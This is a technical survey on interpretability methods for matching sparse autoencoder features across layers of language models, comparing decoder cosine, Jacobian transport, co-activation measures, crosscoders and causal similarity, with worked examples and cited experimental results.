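A direction can have a strong effect in an experiment and none on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a direction dormant if activations don't vary along it but it could affect the output. Suppose that every activation on ordinary text has the form $(x, 0)$ and the output is the second coordinate. The output is then always 0. Adding $(0,1)$ changes the output to 1, and the averaged map predicts this exactly. But it would be wrong to conclude that the second coordinate does anything when the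 network reads text.

How often this happens in real models is uncertain. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, reran successful interventions while keeping later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of the successes depended on activity outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement did, but only with a method designed to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. The check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that each stay within their normal range. Dormant directions therefore seem to be a limited problem for ordinary interventions in the smaller models, but how much they matter in Qwen remains an open question.

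Features that are active on text can cause a subtler error. Suppose that two features, $c_1=(1,0)$ and $c_2=(0,1)$, are always active together at equal strength. The data then lie on the diagonal, so $c_1+c_2$ is tangent to the data but neither feature's direction is. Let an activation $(x,y)$ produce the later state $3x-2y$. The averaged map predicts that adding one unit of $c_1$ raises the later state by 3, which is correct for steering. But when the first feature rises by one unit on real text, the second does too, so the later state rises by only 1.

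*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that regression also captures what tends to accompany a concept. In the example, regression on natural states gives the correct change of 1 but doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

The averaged map also includes prompts on which a feature is inactive. Mackey and colleagues give the example of a state for *Paris*, which might combine features for France, capital cities and art but is unlikely to include baseball. The baseball direction is ordinary in a sports report, but adding it to the *Paris* state may produce a combination of features that no text produces. The transported direction averages the later layer's responses in both cases, and if a feature is rare, it is inactive on nearly all the prompts in the average.

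For these reasons, the full map may mispredict where a feature goes when text activates it. This is an inference, since Mackey and colleagues did not try to match features between layers. One could test it by averaging $J_xd_i$ only over tokens where latent $i$ is active, then checking whether the result is better than $\bar Jd_i$ at identifying later latents that are active on the same text. A second test, based on the formula for the tangent term, could remove the latent's contribution $z_id_i$ from states where it is active and average the change at the later layer. Neither test would solve the problem of features that always occur together, because removing one of them also produces a state outside the data.

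## Matching features across layers by direction

To follow a feature through the network, a researcher must predict where its direction goes and then recognise the feature at the later layer. Recognising it is hard because standard SAEs, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, analyse each layer in isolation. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of latents for several layers, but public collections such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope contain a separate SAE for each layer.

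### Decoder cosine assumes the identity map

The simplest method compares the two decoder vectors directly:

$$\cos(d_j, d_k) = \frac{d_j^\top d_k}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_k\|}$$

Here $j$ is a latent at layer $\ell$ and $k$ is a latent at a later layer $m$. The partner of $j$ is the latent $k$ with the highest cosine. The method uses only the SAE weights, so it needs no text or model runs.

Matching by direction also assumes that a feature keeps its direction between the two layers, which means replacing the averaged map with the identity. This is often reasonable between neighbouring layers but can fail badly over longer spans. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether a model can detect steering, compared steering vectors with the changes they caused at layer 41. A linear map plus a constant, fitted to 140 concepts, predicted the change for new concepts with a cosine of 0.85. The identity's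 prediction, a rescaled copy of the original vector, reached only 0.44.

### One-to-one matching from weights alone

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, an early matching method that pairs every latent at one layer with exactly one latent at the next. It chooses the pairing $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance between the paired latents' weights. For decoder vectors of equal length, this is the pairing with the highest total decoder cosine.

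The SAEs in their experiments set a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$. These thresholds grow through the network along with the length of the residual stream. To account for this, Balagansky and colleagues divide each encoder vector by its threshold and multiply the decoder vector by the same number, a step they call folding. The SAE's output doesn't change, but the distances do. For unit-length decoder vectors, the method now maximises

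$$\sum_j \theta_j\,\theta_{\pi(j)}\,\cos(d_j, d_{\pi(j)})$$

so latents with high thresholds have more influence on the pairing.

The experimenters tested SAE Match on Gemma 2, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. They asked another language model to compare the written descriptions of matched latents and label each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Folding improved these ratings, but almost no pairs before layer 10 were labeled "same". The SAEs may be partly responsible, since the number of active latents per token varied widely between early layers. Choosing SAEs with more similar counts made the matches better at reconstructing the next layer's state.

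The experimenters also followed features from layers 10, 12 and 20 to all later layers. Similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Chaining the one-layer pairings worked for nearby layers, but over longer distances the chained pairings increasingly differed from those computed directly.

Another test skipped a layer by replacing each active latent at one layer with its partner and constructing the next layer's state from the partners' decoder vectors. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions, but it explained the next layer's state only about as well as the earlier SAE's own reconstruction did without any matching. The test therefore shows that matched latents can replace one another between similar layers, but not that matching captures what the skipped layer changed.

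### Feature flow

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one requirement and match each latent to the one whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. They work backwards to find where a latent came from. A layer's output is the sum of its input, its attention output and its feed-forward output, so they look for the closest match in three SAEs, one trained on each. A close match only in the input suggests that the layer passed the feature on, and one only in the attention or feed-forward output means the layer probably created it.

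To check these interpretations, they ran Gemma 2 2B on web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, and recorded which of the matched latents were active. The cosines were informative about which matches were active, but they did not separate the cases cleanly. For example, when two groups of latents differed only in whether the attention match was active, their attention cosines differed significantly in every test, as expected, but their input cosines also differed in 67% of tests and their feed-forward cosines in 72%.

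They also removed a matched latent's contribution from the state and checked whether the later latent switched off. Removing the nearest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the nearest five, which is good evidence that the ranking matters. But over a single layer, this test is fairly easy to pass. If two latents have nearly parallel decoder vectors, removing the first usually lowers the input to the second through the direct path, whatever the layer computes.

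Laptev and colleagues consider direct matching difficult over long ranges, so for distant layers they chain together the matches between neighbouring layers. Errors can then accumulate, so if each step independently had a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step path would be right about 35% of the time. High cosine similarity can also be a poor guide to matching features between neighbouring layers. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found that 88.0% of strong transitions in one experiment on Pythia-160M had both relevant decoder cosines below 0.7.

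### Transporting the decoder vector

The averaged map estimates how directions change between layers, so matching does not have to assume that they stay fixed. Each latent $j$ at layer $\ell$ is matched to the latent $k$ at layer $m$ whose decoder vector has the highest signed cosine with the transported direction $\bar J d_j$. A separate calculation, $e_k^\top \bar J d_j$, predicts the change in that latent's encoder pre-activation. Here $\bar J$ is averaged directly from layer $\ell$ to layer $m$, because multiplying the averaged maps for successive layers need not give the same result. Following a feature at one token uses only the same-position part of $\bar J$. Once the map is available, matching thousands of latents takes only a few matrix products.

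Suppose a model has two features, *French* and *legal*, and the layers between two SAEs rotate every vector by 60 degrees:

$$\bar J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & -0.87 \\ 0.87 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the earlier layer, the *French* latent has decoder vector $(1, 0)$ and the *legal* latent has $(0, 1)$. At the later layer, their decoder vectors are $(0.50, 0.87)$ and $(-0.87, 0.50)$, respectively.

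| Earlier latent | Later latent | Decoder cosine | Cosine after transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| *French* | *French* | 0.50 | 1 |
| *French* | *legal* | −0.87 | 0 |
| *legal* | *French* | 0.87 | 0 |
| *legal* | *legal* | 0.50 | 1 |

Matching by decoder cosine wrongly pairs the earlier *legal* latent with the later *French* one, and their cosine of 0.87 makes the match look convincing. Matching by transported direction gives the correct match for both.

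One-to-one matching would have corrected this mistake, because the total cosine is 1.00 for the right pairing and 0 for the wrong one. But it would fail if the rotation were 120 degrees, because the totals would then be −1 for the right pairing and 0 for the wrong one, whereas the transported direction is correct at any angle.

### The push on the encoder

The transported cosine uses decoder vectors but not encoder vectors. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) calls these "representation directions" and "detection directions", respectively.

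In the example, suppose the later *legal* latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector. Adding one unit of the earlier *legal* direction then raises the latent's input by 1. If the input on some prompt is 1.5 below the threshold, adding one unit leaves the latent inactive and adding two activates it, even though the cosine after transport is 1 in both cases.

Raw pushes are hard to compare between latents, because encoder vectors and thresholds differ in size. Folding offers a natural correction. With folded weights the push becomes

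$$\frac{\theta_j}{\theta_k}\, e_k^\top \bar J d_j$$

This is the predicted rise in latent $k$'s input, in units of $k$'s threshold, when latent $j$ is just active enough to fire. It still omits the starting input, which varies from prompt to prompt.

Encoder vectors need a different rule to move between layers. For maps between two models, Sadeghi and Becker carry steering directions forward with the map, but carry probes forward with the transpose of the map in the opposite direction. An encoder vector is a kind of probe, so $\bar J e_j$ is the wrong vector to compare with $e_k$. It is simpler to pull the later encoder vector back to the earlier layer as $\bar J^\top e_k$ and compare it with $e_j$. The two rules agree for a pure rotation, so the mistake of using $\bar J e_j$ would not show up in the example above.

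*J-CoT* (2026) uses the averaged map without having to match features across layers. It gives each layer a dictionary of normalised J-lens vectors, one per token, and describes a state by a few non-negative coefficients on those vectors. To move a state to another layer, it keeps the coefficients and switches to that layer's vectors for the same tokens. This works for features that correspond to tokens, but an SAE latent for something like legal style may have no suitable token.

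### Moving a steering direction between layers

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, give a general formula for using a steering direction at a different site from the one where they found it. They compose the linear parts of the network between layers $p$ and $s$ into one matrix $\Phi_{p\to s}$. A direction $z_p$ from layer $p$ then becomes

$$z_s = \begin{cases}\Phi_{p\to s}\,z_p & \text{if } s \text{ is later than } p\\[2pt] \Phi_{s\to p}^{\dagger}\,z_p & \text{if } s \text{ is earlier than } p\end{cases}$$

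The symbol $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest vector whose image comes as close as possible to $z_p$.

The forward case resembles the transported direction, but it composes linear parts instead of averaging derivatives over prompts. The formula also defines the moved vector but doesn't show that it has the same effect as the original.

Moving backwards adds a problem of its own when a matrix amplifies some directions much more than others. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports such a pattern for the averaged map from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to the final layer. Its singular values fall rapidly, so a few directions account for most of the effect on the output. A small version is

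$$\bar J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pseudo-inverse gives $(0, 10)$ as the earlier-layer vector that produces $(0, 1)$ at the later layer. That vector is ten times as long, and the linear approximation may no longer hold at that length.

The same unevenness can also make forward matching unreliable. If the map shrinks the second coordinate tenfold, the perpendicular vectors $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ become $(0.71, 0.071)$ and $(0.71, -0.071)$, which have a cosine of 0.98. Many unrelated latents could seem to share a partner after transport. A high cosine is weak evidence of a match if most other latents score nearly as high with the same partner.

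### Latents that point the right way but don't fire

Even if the map is exact, the latent it matches to a feature may never fire when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests for this in a toy network whose true features are known. The network stores features in eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs on the network's activations and counted a feature as found if some decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and checked whether the matching latent ever fired.

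| SAE | Features found by direction | Found, but the latent never fired |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Deliberately degraded | 18 of 22 | 3 |

The two silent matches in the well-trained SAE had cosines above 0.999 in absolute value but pointed in the opposite direction. The network had stored two features as opposite ends of one axis, and the SAE had learned a latent for only one end. Keeping the sign of the cosine would have exposed both errors. It would not have helped with a borderline latent in the degraded SAE. That latent had a cosine of 0.92, and whether it fired depended on rounding differences between operating systems.

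Silent latents can still be useful for steering. When Bal set them by hand with the correct sign, they moved the intended output far more than the others. Steering along a matched direction therefore can't show that the latent never fires for the feature.

In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven matched features never fired. That sample is too small to estimate a rate. A few decoder vectors in this SAE were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a nearest match may mean only that the SAE has no better match.

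### One feature that becomes several

The later SAE may also have several latents for a feature that the earlier one represents with a single latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* describes an idealised case, for two SAEs at the same layer, in which the new latents share one decoder vector but are active on separate parts of the text. For example, a *France* latent might split into latents for French food, sport and politics. All three would have the same cosine with the original, so picking the highest-scoring latent would choose one arbitrarily and lose the rest of the feature.

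If the new latents have different decoder vectors, none may match well. Suppose the transported direction is $(1, 0)$ and the later latents point along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. Each has a cosine of only 0.6 with the transported direction, but their sum points in exactly that direction. A one-to-one method can't represent either case. A better approach would keep several candidates and test whether their combined contribution reproduces the original feature.

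### Matched latents with different effects

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a latent from one SAE has the same effect as removing its match from another SAE trained on the same layer with a different random seed. The experiments used the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. Both SAEs share one coordinate system, so the correct map between them is the identity. The cases where the effects differed therefore show differences that direction matching misses even when no direction has to be transported.

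Li paired latents one-to-one by decoder cosine, removed each latent and its match in separate runs, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Li called a match strong if the decoder and encoder cosines both exceeded 0.7.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Strong matches that passed |
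|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 |

In these settings, no weak match passed the test, and neither did any of the pairs Li made by shuffling partners. Direction matching therefore finds real counterparts, but two in five strong matches at layer 6 of DINOv2 still failed.

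Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Li also replaced the single match with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE, fitted to the first latent's contribution. In the setting where the most latents passed, this raised the number that passed only from 1,790 to 1,852.

Li could predict most outcomes from the latents' contributions at the layer itself. For decoder vectors of unit length, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the first, is

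$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how well the two activations agree across the data, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the strengths are equal and the directions identical, $\rho = 0.8$ gives an error of 0.4, which is above Li's limit of 0.25. A rule based on this error was wrong on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on decoder and encoder cosines was wrong on 57 to 86. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

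The formula extends to latents at different layers if the averaged map is accurate. Latent $j$ then contributes $z_j\bar J d_j$ at the later layer, and latent $k$ contributes $z_k d_k$. The error has the same form, but $c$ is now the cosine between $\bar J d_j$ and $d_k$, and $r$ is the ratio of the second contribution's strength to the first's. The averaged map improves only $c$ and the predicted size. Finding $\rho$ still requires running both SAEs on text.

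In one example from *Steering Awareness*, a steering vector's predicted effect would be a poor guide to which later feature represents the same concept. The paper's fitted map predicted that a steering vector for *anger* would cause a later change that suppressed anger. The predicted change scored 95.8 for "Yes", compared with −1.7 for the original vector, and the score for "detect" also rose strongly. A latent that matched this direction would more plausibly represent reporting that something was detected than anger.

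### The test that is missing

No published experiment seems to have tested whether transported decoder vectors $\bar J d_j$ match the right latents in a later SAE of a language model. In the closest test, *Activation Transport Operators* (Szablewski and Masiak, 2025) fitted a linear map from a token's state at one layer to its state at a later layer, then measured how well the predicted state reproduced the component along each later decoder vector.

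The map explained more than 95% of the variance for many features over spans of one and four layers ending at layer 10, and for fewer features over longer spans. Linear transport involved an estimated 2,200 dimensions over one layer, 1,450 over seven and 1,290 over ten. Transport was generally weaker in later layers, although for layer 21 it was worst over ten layers and improved over longer spans.

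These results suggest that one matrix can carry a good deal of feature information between nearby layers. But the prediction uses the whole earlier state, so it doesn't identify which earlier latent, if any, the later feature came from. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that their map can't show whether the network carried a feature forward or the feature is a linear combination of earlier ones. Because the map is a regression, it also captures features that merely occur together.

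*SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark on toy language models, computes the single-input version of the encoder push, $e_k^\top J_x d_j$, for active latents across a feed-forward block and the direct path around it. A natural next step would be to average this over inputs and compare the result with measured activations.

A direct test could use a model with public SAEs at every layer, such as Gemma-2-2B:

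1. Compute same-position averaged maps over spans of one, five and ten layers.
2. For each earlier latent, choose a partner by decoder cosine, by cosine after transport and by folded push. Use a fitted regression map as a further comparison.
3. On new text, remove the earlier latent's contribution wherever it is active, and record how much each later latent changes relative to its usual variation.
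4. Check separately whether the chosen partner is active on the same tokens, since a strong causal effect alone doesn't make two latents the same feature.
5. Report the cases where the methods choose different partners, and include shuffled partners as a control.

Over one layer, the methods would probably agree on most latents, so the overall success rate would be a weak test of the averaged map. Over ten layers, decoder cosine should do worse, but the averaged map may also lose much of its signal to cancellation. A span of about five layers could be the most informative, because SAE Match still found related features at that distance, although their similarity was already declining.

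## Matching features by when they are active

Matching features by direction requires a map between the two layers, even if that map is the identity, but comparing their activations does not. At every token, one can record how active a latent is at the earlier layer and how active another is at the later layer, whatever coordinates the layers use. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) compares activations across separate SAEs for images and text, and treats correlated activity on matching image–text pairs as a sign of a shared concept.

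### Measures of shared activity

Let $z_j$ be the activation of latent $j$ at layer $\ell$ and $z_k$ that of latent $k$ at a later layer $m$, both at the same token. Their co-activation is

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

where the mean is over the tokens of some body of text. Activations are never negative, so the value runs from 0, when the latents are never active together, to 1, when their activations are proportional. It is also the $\rho$ that Li needed, besides the decoder cosine, to predict whether two latents make the same contribution.

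Pearson correlation first subtracts each latent's mean, which matters for common latents but hardly at all for rare ones. For example, two unrelated latents that are each active on half of all tokens, always at strength 1, have a co-activation of 0.5 and a Pearson correlation of 0.

Other measures only count the tokens on which the latents are active. For example, in a text of 10,000 tokens, the earlier latent might be active on 100 tokens, the later one on 80, and both on 60.

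- Jaccard similarity is the overlap divided by the tokens on which at least one is active: $60/120 = 0.5$.
- Sufficiency is the share of the earlier latent's tokens on which the later one is also active: $60/100 = 0.6$.
- Necessity is the share of the later latent's tokens on which the earlier one is also active: $60/80 = 0.75$.

If both latents have strength 1 whenever they are active, co-activation is the geometric mean of sufficiency and necessity, here 0.67. Co-activation therefore doesn't show which latent is broader, but sufficiency and necessity do.

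### From running totals to tested matches

The approach goes back at least to Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, who compared latents at neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small by Pearson correlation and the three counting measures. The general procedure is:

1. Run the model on a body of text and compute the activations of both SAEs at every token.
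2. Keep running totals of $z_j$, $z_j^2$ and $z_jz_k$, or of the counts.
3. Compute the chosen measure from the totals, and match each earlier latent to the later latent with the highest value.
4. Test the match by ablation. Subtract $z_jd_j$ from the earlier state wherever latent $j$ is active, leave the rest of the state unchanged, run the layers in between, and record how much latent $k$ changes.

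The running totals make this feasible. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and each SAE has 24,576 latents, so the 10 million tokens that Balcells and colleagues used produce about 3 trillion activations. But the totals for one pair of layers fit in a table of about 600 million entries.

Some latents continue almost unchanged. One for the word *panic* has a counterpart at each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. But at a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. The experimenters chose this threshold by reading descriptions of matched latents and judging whether they meant the same thing. They also tried matching latents by the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors, but dropped it after unpromising early results.

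Balcells and colleagues describe some groups of latents as logic gates. For example, when a later latent for Estonia was active, two earlier latents, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for Estonian place names, were almost always active too (necessity of at least 0.999). They interpret this as an AND gate, but high necessity doesn't show that the two earlier latents together are enough to activate the later one.

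The ablation test used pairs sampled across the whole range of similarity. The average effect of removing the earlier latent rose with all four measures, least clearly with Jaccard similarity, but the relationship was weak.

### One activation for several layers

A crosscoder builds the matching into training. It gives each latent a single activation, computed from several layers at once, and a separate decoder vector for each layer:

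$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell e_{i,\ell}^\top h_\ell + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = c_\ell + \sum_i z_i\, d_{i,\ell}$$

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, point out that a crosscoder defines a feature by the data on which it is active and lets its direction change between layers. They trained one on all layers of an 18-layer model. It achieved a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Clustering SAE latents with similar activations could in theory give the same result, but Lindsey and colleagues expect the randomness of SAE training to make this difficult.

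Most decoder directions were far more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature remained strong. Some features persisted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly. A second crosscoder compared the residual stream before a feed-forward network with that network's output. Features present in both had only weakly similar directions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that feed-forward networks pass on many features without nonlinear changes but in a different direction. If so, cosine similarity between decoder directions would fail to match these features, but the averaged map could still predict their new directions.

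A crosscoder can also be used to test the averaged map without matching features, because the decoder vectors $d_{i,\ell}$ and $d_{i,m}$ already belong to the same latent. The test would compare the cosine between $\bar J_{\ell\to m}d_{i,\ell}$ and $d_{i,m}$ with the cosine between $d_{i,\ell}$ and $d_{i,m}$.

A crosscoder latent can have decoder vectors at many layers while its activation depends on only one or two. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four models. They blanked one layer's input at a time, measured the relative change in each latent's activation, and divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest. The result is 1 if a latent depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. In Pythia-410M the average was about 2, but the same ratio computed from the lengths of the decoder vectors was above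 7. The decoder vector at layer $m$ may therefore describe whatever tends to accompany a signal at layer $\ell$, in which case a mismatch between that vector and the averaged map's prediction wouldn't prove the map wrong.

Demou and colleagues tie each latent's weights across layers and blank random layers during training. The two changes together roughly doubled the dependence score. Latents with high scores responded to concepts such as US states and cities, and those with low scores to digits or punctuation. A language model classified 1,195 to 3,319 latents per model as meaningful concepts, up from 128 to 405 in standard crosscoders. However, single latents identified a text's topic, language or sentiment better without the random blanking (average F1 scores of 74–82, against 68–74 with it), so wider dependence on layers doesn't explain that improvement.

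Kaneko and colleagues keep a separate set of latents for each layer but train each set to predict the next. Their method decodes one layer's latents into a predicted state for the next layer, encodes that state with the next layer's encoder, and penalises any difference between the result and that layer's actual latents. Training starts at the last layer and works backwards. In eight models, latents at neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than they did with other methods. Training rewards a similar correspondence, so they treat their intervention and ablation tests as the main independent evidence.

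### Matching by similar contexts

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) matches latents that are active in similar contexts, even if they are not active on the same tokens, as co-activation requires. For each latent, it takes the tokens on which the latent is most active, weights them by activation, and represents each token by the model's state at one layer, the same for both latents. Each latent becomes a weighted cloud of points. The distance between two latents is the Wasserstein distance between their clouds, which measures how far the weight must move, at minimum, to turn one cloud into the other.

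Two latents for French cities, one most active on *Lyon* and the other on *Marseille*, could thus be close even if they are never active together. This helps when there are few shared tokens, but it could also merge latents that cover different parts of the same topic.

Cao and colleagues compared their method with feature flow and SAE Match, which match decoder vectors, and with attribution patching, which picks the latent with the largest estimated effect. A language model described each latent from its activating tokens, then judged whether the descriptions of the two latents in a pair were similar. The table shows the percentage of 100 pairs it judged similar.

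| Model and layers | Semantic optimal transport | Feature flow | SAE Match | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

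The advantage is small in GPT-2 and large in Gemma. One likely reason is that the GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, while the Gemma SAEs read the output of the feed-forward networks. The direct path can preserve a feature's direction in the residual stream, but two feed-forward networks may use different directions for similar features. The Gemma results are therefore weaker evidence against decoder matching in the residual stream than they appear.

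The scoring also favours matching by context, because the judge saw descriptions based on activating tokens. A more neutral test replaced latents with their matches and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Most methods were nearly tied on this test. Volunteers also compared matches for latents that respond to particular digits in sums, without knowing which method had produced each match. They ranked the context-based matches well above the others, but all these latents came from a single layer.

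Attribution patching matched features poorly in GPT-2, even between neighbouring layers. A latent that strongly affects a later latent often represents a different concept, as in the earlier example of a *France* direction that raises a *Paris* latent.

### Strong transitions that decoder cosine misses

Droste and colleagues looked for later features that depend on two earlier ones. Each candidate is a triple, written $s + u \to t$. The state feature $s$ is in the residual stream before a layer, the update feature $u$ is in the output of that layer's feed-forward network, and the target feature $t$ is in the residual stream after the layer. Each of these three sites has its own SAE.

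In Pythia-160M, they ran 20 million tokens through the model and compared layer 7 with layer 8. For each token they kept the 64 most active latents at each site. They also encoded the state after layer 8 with and without the feed-forward output, which gives the change $\Delta z_t$ that the network causes in each target. They then kept the triples with the largest $|z_s z_u \Delta z_t|$ on each token, and scored each triple by

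$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}$$

The condition $s,u$ restricts the mean to tokens where both $s$ and $u$ are active. Suppose the target's average activation is 5 when both are active, 1 when $s$ is active, 1.5 when $u$ is active, and 0.1 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is $(5-1-1.5+0.1)/0.5 = 5.2$. A high score means the target is more active when $s$ and $u$ are both active than we would expect from their separate averages.

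Removing triples with too few examples left 262,735 of about 199 million candidates. The experimenters tested them all on 4 million tokens by subtracting $u$'s contribution from the feed-forward output wherever $s$ and $u$ were both active. They counted an effect as strong if it raised or lowered the target by at least two of the target's standard deviations.

| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
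|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 (highest-ranked) |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, both decoder cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
| Strong, both decoder cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder vector with those of the state and the update. When the cosine between update and target reached 0.7, 70.2% of the triples in Pythia had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples tested. A high cosine is therefore good evidence of a strong effect, but most strong effects occur without one.

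The Gemma result is weaker. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target included 68.2% of the strong effects that the experimenters had found, while a ranking by the cosine between state and target recovered only 13.8%. A ranking is also a fairer test of decoder matching than a fixed threshold, because the nearest match could be correct even when its cosine is below the threshold. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so even 0.4 is a marked similarity.

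The averaged map could have improved the comparison for the state, which has to pass through a layer before the target's SAE reads it, but not the one for the update. The feed-forward output is added directly to the residual stream that the SAE reads, so the correct map for the update is exactly the identity. Removing $u$ changes the target's input by $-z_u\,e_t^\top d_u$, which depends on the target's encoder vector and not on its decoder vector.

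The threshold for a strong effect may also be low for rare features. If a target is active on one token in a thousand, always at strength 1, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.03. A fall of 0.06 then counts as strong, and a poorly aligned update could easily cause a fall that size.

The ablation doesn't show that the state feature is necessary either, because it removes only the update. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the state feature and measured the update. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect. This is evidence that the state feature often helps produce the update, but not that the two must combine to activate the target.

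### Co-activation times the cosine after transport

Direction and activity are independent pieces of evidence. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove this in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, using two pairs of latents that reconstruct their activations perfectly:

- Let every state be a multiple $z$ of one direction. One latent is active when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when it is larger. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0.
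- Let every state be $z(g_1+g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. One latent writes $zg_1$ and the other $zg_2$. Their decoder cosine is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

A third kind of similarity combines the two. To first order, removing latent $j$ changes the output by $q_j = -z_jJd_j$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the SAE's layer to the output. The causal similarity of two latents compares these changes over all the text:

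$$s(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q_j^\top q_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|q_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|q_k\|^2}}$$

For two SAEs at the same site, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that a constant Jacobian gives

$$s(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$$

They don't treat SAEs at different layers, but the same steps work there. What follows is a derivation from their definitions and not a result of theirs. Let $J_\ell$ and $J_m$ be constant Jacobians from layers $\ell$ and $m$ to the same output. Then $q_j = -z_jJ_\ell d_j$ and $q_k = -z_kJ_md_k$, so

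$$\mathbb{E}[q_j^\top q_k] = \mathbb{E}[z_jz_k]\,(J_\ell d_j)^\top(J_md_k)$$

and

$$\mathbb{E}\|q_j\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\|J_\ell d_j\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|q_k\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[z_k^2]\,\|J_md_k\|^2$$

Dividing gives

$$s(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(J_\ell d_j,\ J_md_k)$$

If the output is the state at layer $m$, $J_m$ is the identity and the second factor is the transported cosine from the previous section. We can then compute the second factor from the averaged map and the first by running both SAEs on text.

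| Co-activation | Cosine after transport | Causal similarity | A possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | The same feature at two layers |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | *Python code* and *indented line*, often active together but with different effects |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | *French food* and *French politics*, which both promote *France* but in different texts |

Matching by activity alone would accept the second pair, and matching by direction alone would accept the third. The product rejects both.

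The Jacobian matters even when two decoder vectors are nearly parallel. For example, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. If the first coordinate has no effect on later layers, the two vectors have exactly opposite effects, and the causal similarity of their features is the negative of their co-activation.

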